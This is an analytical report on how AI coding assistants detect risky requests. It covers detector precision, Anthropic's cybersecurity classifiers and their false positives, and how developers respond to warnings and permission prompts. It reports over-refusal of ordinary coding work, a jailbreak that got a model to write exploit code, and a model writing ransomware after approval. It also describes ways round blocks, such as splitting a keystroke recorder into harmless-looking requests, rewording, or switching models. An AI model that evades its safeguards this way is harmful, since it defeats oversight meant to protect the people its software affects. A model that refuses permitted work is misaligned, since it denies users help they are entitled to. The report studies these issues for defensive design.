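Verification favours people who already have credentials. Anthropic's programme isn't open to users on its free plan, and an individual can't get Red Team Access however skilled they are. OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and an established firm can presumably show this more easily than a beginner.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives further reasons for turning an organisation down. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the organisation's identity, or may worry that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns about misuse are sensible, but a hospital's security team in a country that Anthropic considers risky gets less help than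 a team elsewhere to protect the same kinds of patients.

Access is also hard to pass on. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from extending their access to customers. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose staff do security work for clients, and from some defensive products, but not yet from products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A small clinic without a security team would therefore depend on a vendor to do its security work.

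### Why the clinic's form passes untouched

The receptionist's request for a patient form belongs in Anthropic's benign category, with secure coding and debugging. The classifiers screen for help that an attacker could use, and a form with no access control contains none. The form is dangerous because it gives patients too little protection. Verifying the receptionist wouldn't help either, since it would confirm only that they work at a clinic.

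A request for the form could trigger the safeguards by mistake. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said in June that even asking Fable to "write secure code" triggered them. A receptionist who had learned to add those words might then have received a form written by a weaker model. Anthropic would count this as a false positive, and it should be less likely with Fable 5.2, which blocks fewer requests.

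The clinic gets some indirect protection because criminals can't easily use Fable to attack it. But breaking into a badly built form may take no special skill or AI model, as the Linkable case showed.

The keystroke recorder is more likely to be blocked. Anthropic prohibits the development of spyware and stalkerware, software for secretly tracking what someone does, and a recorder hidden from staff could easily count as either. Its published categories don't mention workplace monitoring that staff know about, so a lawful version might be allowed, or it might fall within the safety margin and be blocked.

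If an honest manager's request for employee-monitoring software were blocked, verified access would be of little use, because both companies designed their programmes for security work. An identity check could establish that the manager's company exists, but not whether anyone has told the staff about the monitoring.

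## Can an assistant tell from a request what is risky?

An assistant has to judge a request's risk correctly to know when to warn the user, block the request or call in a reviewer. A check that is right most of the time can still raise mostly false alarms if few requests are risky.

Suppose, using invented figures, that users send one million coding requests and 1 in 1,000 is risky. A detector that catches 95% of the risky requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise 950 true alarms and 19,980 false ones, a precision of about 4.5%. A reviewer who opened every flagged request would read about 21 harmless ones for each risky one.

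If 20% of the requests were risky, the same detector would have a precision of about 92%. In general,

precision = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, c is the share of risky requests that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags.

| Base rate | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
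| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 16,000 | 92% |

The top row is plausible for misuse, since few people who ask for software want to hurt anyone with it. The bottom rows are plausible for accidental risk. About 11% of the applications in Deng and colleagues' collection were live, and nearly all the live ones they audited had an exploitable flaw, so roughly 10% were probably both public and unsafe. The share is presumably higher among applications that hold medical histories.

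A misuse flag is therefore weak evidence. A flagged request in the top row is about 45 times as likely to be risky as a random one, but about 95% of such requests are still harmless. A flag justifies asking the user a question, or a more severe response if the possible harm is extreme.

Most flags for accidental risk would be correct, but the assistant would raise 206,000 of them per million requests. With about a fifth of requests flagged, it makes more sense for the assistant to add the usual protections every time than to send each case to a person.

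The illustration assumes the detector is equally good at spotting both kinds of risk. For accidents, it is much easier to see that a form will need protection than to predict which protection the code will lack. When the agent in the SusVibes tests picked likely weaknesses from a list, it chose so many that at most about 15% of its predictions could have been right.

### What a real detector achieves

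*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic has used since June. Right after Claude responds, it receives a short instruction to assess the conversation and state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a human should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the detector flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

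If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, catching 78% of them and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest would produce 780 true alarms and 9,990 false ones per million conversations, so about 7% of alarms would be correct. The real figure could be higher or lower, because Zhang and colleagues compared Claude's assessments with another AI system's assessments, not with the truth. Self-assessment also has an advantage over request-time assessment, because it can take into account Claude's answer and everything that came before it. Reviewers can use the urgency score to check the worst cases first, which makes the low precision easier to manage.

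A second check can raise precision a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity. The probe sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate AI model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

In the illustration, the first check would send 20,930 requests to the second, and 4.5% of them would be risky, compared with 0.1% of all requests. If the second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would flag about 900 risky requests and 400 innocent ones, a precision of 69%. In practice the mistakes will overlap because both checks use the same conversation, so if one wrongly flags an innocent request, the other may well do so too. Requiring both checks to flag a request also roughly doubles the share of risky requests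 missed, from 5% to almost 10%.

### When a flag is worth a delay

Even a flag that is probably wrong can justify a review if the possible harm is large enough. An assistant should escalate when

probability of risk × harm that the review would avert > cost of the delay

A review delays the software and takes up the reviewer's time. It would prevent less than the total harm if the reviewer might miss the problem, or if the user could ignore the decision and get the software elsewhere.

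Here is the rule applied to the two example requests, again with invented figures:

| | Clinic's form | Keystroke recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of risk | 30% that it goes live with real histories and no working access control | 5% that the manager wants to spy on staff |
| Harm if this happens | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Share of the harm a review would avert | 60% | 10% |
| Expected harm averted | £9,000 | £100 |
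| Cost of the delay | £300 | £300 |
| Escalate? | Yes | No |

For the clinic, the assistant should escalate as long as the probability is above 1%, so its estimate could be nearly 30 times too high without changing the answer.

The recorder's result depends mainly on what the reviewer can check. If the reviewer can only ask whether the staff know, a dishonest manager will say yes, which is why the review averts so little of the harm in the table. Doubling the probability of risk to 10% would still not justify the delay. But if the reviewer could ask for the written impact assessment that UK law requires and the notice sent to staff, and this raised the share of harm averted to 50%, the expected benefit would be £500 and the assistant should escalate.

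The clinic's column is also based on the assumption that a review at the time of the request is the only chance to prevent the leak. If the assistant could be sure of a review before release, an earlier one would prevent little extra harm, and building first would be the better choice under the rule. The 30% would also be lower if the assistant included access control from the start.

If a request could contribute to something as damaging as an attack on a power grid, stopping it might be worthwhile even if the chance of that were only 1 in 1,000.

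### The safety margin

Anthropic applies the same logic when it keeps a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. A classifier typically scores each request, and a wider margin means a stricter threshold for letting requests through.

False positives rise steeply as an assistant catches more of the risky requests. In the illustration, an assistant with a stricter threshold might catch 99% of the risky requests instead of 95%, but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones instead of 2%. It would then stop 40 more risky requests and 79,920 more harmless ones, or about 2,000 harmless requests for each additional risky one. That would be far too many if the 40 came from managers who wanted keystroke recorders, but it might be justified if a few of them came from people attacking hospitals.

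Anthropic has some reason to worry about missed cases. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 the company disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers tried to break into roughly thirty organisations using Claude Code, which did most of the work on its own.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains a second purpose of the margin. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and many unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only tasks that were probably harmless anyway.

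In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its own tests then showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only a borderline task that the safeguards blocked out of caution.

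Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned with it on 1 July. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A provider's incentives can lead it to flag more requests than it should under the decision rule. One publicised bypass took Anthropic's best models offline for more than two weeks, even though the company considered it minor. The harm from false positives is spread over many users, who each lose a little time or get a weaker answer.

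A provider can also reduce false positives by improving its classifier rather than just loosening the threshold. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its classifier should catch, described harmless uses in detail, got feedback from experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Loosening the threshold on the old classifier would have let more of that research through.

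### False positives in 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 was released in April with new safeguards. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 complaints that month in Claude Code's public issue tracker about blocks on seemingly harmless work. The blocked material included prompts in Russian and exercises for a cybersecurity course. Some users also said the safeguards ignored exemptions Anthropic had already granted them.

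Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into both a false positive and a missed case. Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares a change. The safeguards blocked the request as a violation of the usage policy. Anthropic later approved Helton for dual-use security work, though not for writing ransomware, and Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware on request.

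Complaints like these are good evidence that a kind of error exists. An engineer who reads that Russian prompts are triggering blocks knows what to test next. But complaints are poor evidence of how common the error is. Thirty reports could come from thirty blocked requests or a million, since most people who are blocked won't file a report. The number of reports also rises when a product gains users or the press covers the problem. Some of the people complaining may have had bad intentions, and nobody reading the tracker can check. Requests that the assistant should have blocked but didn't rarely appear in the tracker, because an attacker who gets help has no reason to complain.

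When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called this "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the fallback much more often in their own tests.

The two observations are compatible because the 5% is the share of sessions in which any fallback occurred, not a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flagged. Anthropic also counted correct fallbacks, and included those for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity.

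A session can contain many requests, so the fallback rate per request could be far below 5%. If each of 20 requests had an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one. The rate per request could be far above 5% for someone who discusses vulnerabilities all day, because the average includes many users who never mention security.

it-daily's *False Positives* collects developers' reports from July of fallbacks to a weaker model during ordinary programming. In one case, a request to search source code for unused lines triggered a switch from Fable 5 to Opus. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in the project files could set off the classifier. If the reports are right, a Rust programmer who marks risky code as "unsafe", as the language requires, is more likely to lose access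 to the stronger model.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes its improvement as both 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the second figure. The two measures differ because interventions include correct blocks.

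Part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, so it now allows some requests that the old safeguards blocked. That helps defenders as much as a better classifier would, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at recognising harmless requests.

In the latest figures, Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60%, and Pogorelec reports that it cut biology blocks by about 40%. Two successive cuts of 60% would leave cybersecurity interventions about 84% below those of Fable 5. This is a rough estimate because one cut is per session in Claude Code and the other covers several products.

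A test in the system card for Fable 5.1 is the closest Anthropic comes to measuring false positives directly. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The test avoids most of the problems with complaints and session counts, but it relies on the grader to recognise defensive work and leaves out developers whose work was unrelated to security.

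### Tests that count both kinds of error

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only malicious requests. A fair test also has to include harmless requests and count how often the model helps with them.

The system card for Fable 5.1 includes such a test for Claude Code. The test has 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware and for software that monitors people without their consent. Another 61 prompts are harmless or dual-use, and Claude should help with them. These include requests to test a website for vulnerabilities or analyse the results of a penetration test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times without the extra classifiers it uses in its products, so the results show how the models respond on their own.

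| Model | Malicious prompts refused | Harmless and dual-use prompts helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Opus 5 was the most helpful with legitimate work and the least likely to refuse malicious work, which is the expected trade-off. The trade-off isn't fixed, since Mythos 5 refused as much malicious work as Sonnet 5 while helping with more of the legitimate prompts. Differences as small as 0.4 percentage points mean little because they amount to only two or three runs out of 610.

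Half the prompts in this test are malicious, so about 98% of Mythos 5.1's refusals were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 prompts were malicious, the same error rates would mean that about 5% of refusals were correct. Real users would probably see fewer wrongful refusals than this implies, because Anthropic chose harmless prompts for the test that touch on sensitive work, and a request for something like a lunch menu page would hardly ever set off a refusal. Even so, it would be a very large mistake to treat a benchmark score as precision in daily use.

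Harmful coding requests seem harder to recognise than some other kinds. In a test of election-related requests, run without a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67% of 300 harmful prompts and refused none of 300 harmless ones. The two tests may differ in difficulty. Still, a request for a message that misleads voters is often obviously harmful, while a request to test a website for vulnerabilities looks the same whether or not the site's owner has agreed.

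Safeguards can also affect how well a model does ordinary work. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser ones, scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic. When the cybersecurity classifiers intervened, Opus 4.8 finished the task instead. The gap of about five points is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lowered the score. False positives may not explain the whole gap, because some tasks may fall into categories that Anthropic means to block.

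### What a request leaves out

A perfect reader of requests would still make mistakes, because some of what determines the risk isn't in the request.

Whether Anthropic allows work such as penetration testing depends on who is asking and whether they have permission. The user can tell the assistant this, but the assistant usually can't check it. Anthropic's audit for the system card found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

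An assistant can look for something in the task that is hard to fake. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The form of the code is a useful clue but not proof, because anyone can download the source code of an open-source project, and a company may have good reasons to examine a compiled program that it bought.

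A request for the keystroke recorder can contain similar evidence. A manager can lie about whether the staff know they are being recorded, but a request to hide the program from the person at the keyboard is evidence that they don't. A dishonest manager can't leave that feature out without making the recorder less useful for spying. A request without it is weaker evidence that the staff do know, since they may not notice a recorder that isn't hidden.

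The receptionist might make the same first request for a meeting mock-up as for a form that goes live on Monday. It often becomes clear later whether the software will be deployed. In the case Brunner described, the practice imported all its existing patient data into the finished system. An assistant that helped with such an import would learn far more about the risk than it could have from the original request.

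A user who expects a refusal can ask for a recorder in pieces. The separate requests might be for a program that responds to keyboard shortcuts, a way to save text to a file, a nightly upload and a program that starts when the computer does. All four have everyday uses. If each looks as harmless as an ordinary request, the detector in the illustration has only an 8% chance of flagging at least one of them, compared with 95% for a request for the whole recorder.

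Claude's self-assessment covers the whole conversation, so it might detect that the four parts together make a recorder. It would be less likely to do so if the user started a new conversation for each part, or used a different company's assistant for the last one. Anthropic cites attacks that span many requests as one reason for keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. Better detection of split tasks therefore leaves users with somewhat less privacy.

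Sophisticated attackers can make a whole project look legitimate. In biology, Anthropic warns that such attackers know how to make dangerous tasks resemble ordinary research. The two are hard to tell apart because ordinary research can also involve dangerous material. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The receptionist may also split the project across several requests, without meaning to hide anything. The form might start as a page where patients confirm their phone number. A week later the receptionist asks for a box for allergies, then a list of current medicines, then a way for staff to search by surname. No single request is for a medical records system, but the clinic ends up with one, and a low risk rating from the first day would be badly out of date.

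The assistant could reassess the software whenever a change would let it store a new kind of data, make it available to new people or put it online. To do this, the assistant would need an up-to-date description of the whole application, which it can often get by reading the existing files. It would then be assessing a project that already has code, with much more information than the receptionist's latest sentence provides.

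## Do developers heed warnings or work around them?

Even an accurate assessment by an assistant protects patients only if somebody acts on it. The receptionist can click past a warning, and a manager whose request is blocked can try another assistant. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to warnings about software that doesn't exist yet. But programmers have used code scanners for decades, and that history shows fairly clearly which warnings they act on.

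### Why programmers ignore code scanners

Code scanning, which researchers usually call static analysis, finds real flaws, but many programmers don't use it. For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and watched most of them use a scanner. All 20 thought scanners were worth using, but they had many complaints.

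Nineteen developers said the tools didn't explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Seventeen had trouble adjusting the tool to their needs, and 15 disliked how it fitted into their work. One developer said of scanners, "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it". Fourteen complained about the output, such as false alarms and lists of thousands of warnings. The difficulty developers mentioned most often was the lack of a good "quick fix", a repair the tool can apply itself.

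Sixteen of the 20 programmers worked at one large company, so the counts don't show how common each complaint is among programmers generally. The complaints are more useful than the counts, because Google encountered most of them on a much larger scale.

### Google's limit on unhelpful warnings

Google failed three times to get its engineers to use a scanner called FindBugs, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). In 2006 a small team ran the scanner every night and put the results on a web page, which few engineers visited. The team then sorted the warnings by hand and reported the important ones. During a dedicated week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Finally, the team posted warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague checks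 a change before it is added to the company's code. Engineers stopped trusting these comments because too many were false alarms.

Google's later system strictly limited false or unhelpful warnings. Some checks stopped the build when code was compiled, so Google allowed them no false alarms. It had tried milder compiler warnings, but engineers ignored them. Other checks showed warnings during code review, through a platform called Tricorder, and Google allowed up to 10% of these to be unhelpful. Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it seemed to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies.

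Every Tricorder warning had a "Not useful" button, which sent a complaint to whoever wrote the check. If complaints passed the 10% limit, the Tricorder team switched the check off until its author improved it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. Programmers applied the ready-made repair about 3,000 times a day.

Google counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer did nothing useful about it, even if the warning was correct. One check, for example, flagged calls that passed too many values to a certain function. About once a week, an engineer complained that the check was wrong, but the check was right every time. The team added an explanation of what the function accepts, and the complaints stopped.

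Misuse flags would far exceed Google's limit on effective false positives, since about 95% of them were false alarms in the earlier illustration. Flags for accidental risk came close to the limit. But even a correct warning about access control would count as an effective false positive if a receptionist didn't understand it and carried on regardless.

### The same reports at a different moment

Facebook's experience with a scanner called Infer is better evidence about timing, because the scanner stayed the same. At first, Infer ran once a night over the code of Facebook's Android app. Infer's developers assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to the programmers who seemed best able to deal with them, and almost none were fixed, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. When Facebook instead showed Infer's reports during code review, as comments on the change that had caused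 the problem, programmers fixed more than 70% of them.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the first batch was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Facebook's programmers gave two reasons. A report about old code forced them to drop what they were doing and remember something else, and it often reached someone who no longer worked on that code.

Google found a similar pattern when it surveyed its engineers. They considered 74% of the problems flagged during compilation to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in the company's codebase. Testing and review had probably caught the more serious problems in that code, so the timing of the warnings doesn't explain the whole difference.

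Many ready-made repairs now come from AI. GitHub's Copilot Autofix, for instance, suggests a repair for each code-scanning alert it can handle, and GitHub shows organisations how many alerts they have fixed this way. These totals are a poor guide to how often programmers accept the suggestions, partly because they leave out the ones programmers rejected. The counting method has also changed. According to GitHub's *CodeQL pull requests insights on security overview now cover all protected branches* (2026), GitHub used to count only repairs to a project's main version and now includes other protected versions, so an organisation's total could rise, even for past months, without anyone fixing more alerts.

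### Blocks that a developer can override

A warning that stops the work is harder to ignore. GitHub's push protection scans code as a programmer uploads it and blocks the upload if it finds a secret, such as a password or access key. The programmer can remove the secret or, if it seems harmless, override the block. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that push protection would be on by default for public projects. People can also switch it off entirely, though GitHub advises against that because they can always override a single block.

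GitHub took care to make the blocks accurate. When it introduced push protection, it limited the feature to 69 kinds of secret that its scanner could recognise reliably, and it had also changed the format of its own keys to make them easier to spot. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak et al., 2023) found that GitHub's scanner had a precision of 75%, while the next best had 46%. The paper cites an older warning that people may stop using a tool that gives many false alarms, so that it ends up catching nothing.

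In October 2026, GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced plans to add to push protection an AI model that goes beyond fixed patterns by judging a possible secret from its context. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub's model for secret detection*, report that the model raised a weighted measure of acceptance by 11.5% and cut the median scanning time by 86%. Speed matters because a warning is much less effective after the programmer has moved on.

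GitHub says push protection had blocked millions of secrets in public projects by 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how often people override the block. GitHub gives each organisation its own counts of blocked and overridden uploads, along with the reasons people chose for overriding.

*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) gives the best account of those reasons. It covers a software company with more than 1,000 engineers that used a tool much like push protection. Rahman and colleagues examined a year of its records and surveyed developers who had overridden the tool within the previous seven days. They made the survey anonymous because some developers who took trial versions of it had worried about being blamed for security problems.

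The developers called half of the warnings false alarms, though the true share may be lower because people who override a warning have a motive to call it false. The overrides of the other half are more worrying because more accurate warnings wouldn't have prevented them. Some developers were short of time or thought the risk was low. Others were working on a project that would never reach customers, or found it too hard to remove a secret from the project's history.

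The company recorded each override and scanned the code again later to catch real secrets that had got through the first check. Rahman and colleagues recommend that other organisations do the same.

GitHub also lets an organisation require a reviewer's approval for each override, and GitHub (2024) shows the number of requests and the average review time. This form of escalation already works in ordinary programming. The reviewer's job is much easier than assessing the receptionist's request, though, because the suspected password is on the screen.

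### Browser warnings before and after redesign

Web browsers show security warnings to people who may know little about security. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked past about a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections, but 70.2% of Chrome's. Users heeded many of the warnings, contrary to the belief that everyone ignores them, and their reactions depended heavily on which warning they saw.

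Google then redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections so that more people would understand it and more would turn back. Felt and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that the redesign failed at the first aim, but the share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, apparently because the new design made the safe choice much more prominent. This suggests that an assistant could steer the clinic's receptionist towards a login without first teaching them about access control. But people can heed a warning without understanding it, so the receptionist might remove the login later.

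Reeder and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just heeded or ignored a warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and no single problem, such as people getting used to warnings, explained most of the failures. Getting used to warnings seems likely to be a bigger problem with coding assistants, because they can interrupt their users far more often than a browser does.

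### Approving an agent's commands

In Claude Code's manual mode, users can get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. They approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

Most commands are safe and even a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they are tired of permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

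Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's safety classifier.

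| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected the command** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught only six more dangerous commands than auto mode did alone. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more questions, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

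Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to make auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model judged how harmful each action was and whether the user had asked for it. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

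When auto mode blocks a command, it gives Claude the reason, and Claude usually finds a safer way to do the job. The user hears about it only if Claude needs a decision or auto mode blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt by Claude and doesn't interrupt the user.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' assistants. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every question carefully, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

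These figures are evidence against asking the receptionist to approve an assistant's actions one by one, but weaker evidence against asking a single question before the work starts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may want a different design. But they show that people read plans and are willing to disagree with them, and an assistant would naturally raise its concerns about the clinic's form in a plan.

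### What blocked users did in 2026

Users who can't override a block have to do something else, as some did when the new safeguards in Claude Opus 4.7 stopped harmless work. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* (2026), a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, users report being blocked while working on a web calculator, a game and a scheduling program for an assembly line. The user working on the scheduling program gave up and switched to a GPT model after the safeguards blocked the message "hello!".

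Other users went back to Opus 4.6, which one said was the only thing that had worked. Some reworded their requests or explained what the project was for. One of them decided that the block had been reasonable because the request was unclear, and found that Claude's work improved after they explained the purpose. Another objected that users pay for each extra attempt, so a mistaken block wastes their money as well as their time.

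Most people who post in such a thread have a problem, so the thread can't show how many blocked users chose each option. But these reactions aren't surprising, because the companies recommended several of them. A member of Cursor's staff suggested switching models or, for genuine security work, applying to Anthropic's verification programme. The error message Helton received from Claude Code also suggested editing the request, starting a new session or trying an older model.

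This advice makes sense if most blocked requests are harmless, as they probably are. But someone with bad intentions has the same options. Sending people to an older model limits the damage if that model lacks the dangerous skill, though an older model can still write the keystroke recorder.

When a user responds by adding a believable purpose, the assistant gets information that may improve both its judgement and its code. The provider learns nothing more from a user who leaves for another company, and can no longer protect anyone from that user's software.

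### What a block can still prevent

Users can also switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machines. It runs without the provider's classifiers, and nobody can suspend the user's account. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones in coding and cybersecurity.

This gap makes no difference for the keystroke recorder, because such programs are old and simple. A refusal keeps the assistant from taking part and may make a hesitant manager think again, but it can't stop anyone determined to get the software.

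A block can achieve more if the ability is new, like the one OpenAI's latest models showed in the AI Security Institute's network test, because the block works until a freely available model can do the same. Defenders can use those months to find and repair the weaknesses first, provided they have access to the blocked ability themselves. The case for a block therefore depends on what people do with that time.

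Switching assistants matters differently when the risk is accidental. If an assistant holds the clinic's form for review and the receptionist, who has a deadline, uses another assistant instead, the patients may be worse off than if the first assistant had built a reasonably safe form.

The invented figures from the escalation rule illustrate how much this could matter. A review of the form averted £9,000 of expected harm and cost £300 in delay. Suppose that every receptionist who leaves gets a form from a less careful assistant, which raises the chance of a £50,000 leak from 30% to 60%. Each departure then adds £15,000 of expected harm. If more than about 36% of receptionists left, the reviews would do more harm than good. Nobody knows the real share, but a provider could measure how many users abandon a project when it makes them wait, and should do so before making reviews compulsory.

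### Warnings about code that doesn't exist yet

Warnings from code scanners worked when they arrived at the right moment, were nearly always right, came with a fix and gave programmers an easy way to object. A warning based only on a request for software can have some of these features, but this is easier to achieve when the request is for the clinic's form than when it is for the keystroke recorder.

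A warning before the code is written reaches the receptionist while they are thinking about the form, so it doesn't interrupt other work or concern something they built months ago. No finished code has to change. But the receptionist has to imagine a flaw in something that nobody has written, without a faulty line to look at as Facebook's programmers had. The assistant can make this easier by describing the result, for instance that a neighbour who finds the web address could read a patient's medical history.

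Accuracy is harder, because the assistant can't know in advance which protections the code will lack. If it warns about a flaw and then writes code without that flaw, the warning is a kind of false alarm. Users who see several false alarms may learn to skip the warnings, as Anthropic's testers did with the permission questions.

This problem mostly disappears if the assistant builds in access control by default and supplies a fix instead of a warning. Havens (2026) similarly argues in *Secret protection must scale with software* that tools that let people create more software should also do more to protect it.

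The assistant then has to heed the warning itself. An AI doesn't get tired of reading warnings, but it can still ignore them, as some agents did in Deng and colleagues' reruns. Google's engineers ignored compiler warnings too, and Google solved the problem by turning the warnings into errors that stopped the build. An assistant could likewise be required to pass a test of the access control before it calls the form finished.

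None of this helps much with the keystroke recorder. Offering a version that notifies staff solves the problem only if the manager wants to stay within the law. Making it easy to object is also a weakness here, because a dishonest manager can object as easily as an honest one. Google could trust the clicks on its "Not useful" button because its engineers had little to gain by lying about a bug.

An objection to a warning is often useful information. The clinic's receptionist may reply that the form is only a mock-up for a meeting, and the assistant should usually accept that. Johnson and colleagues interviewed a developer who wanted to be able to tell a scanner that a warning didn't matter now but might later, under certain conditions. An assistant could keep such a note with the project, fill the mock-up with invented patients, and raise the warning again if someone tries to import real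 records or put the form online.

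## Can human reviewers keep up?

If an assistant holds the clinic's form for review, a person has to examine it before the receptionist goes elsewhere. The wait depends on how many requests the assistant holds and how long each one takes to review.

Suppose a firm has 200 developers who each make 10 build requests a day, and reviewing a flagged request takes 20 minutes. If the assistant flags 5% of these 2,000 requests, reviewers get 100 cases a day. That is about 33 hours of work, enough to keep more than four people busy full time. If the assistant flags 0.5%, the work takes a little over three hours, and one person can do it in an afternoon.

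Twenty minutes is optimistic, since even Mozilla's short risk meeting takes about 30. In the earlier illustration of accidental risk, a detector flagged about a fifth of all requests. At that rate, this firm would need about 137 hours of review a day, or 17 full-time reviewers for 200 developers.

### Why waits climb near full load

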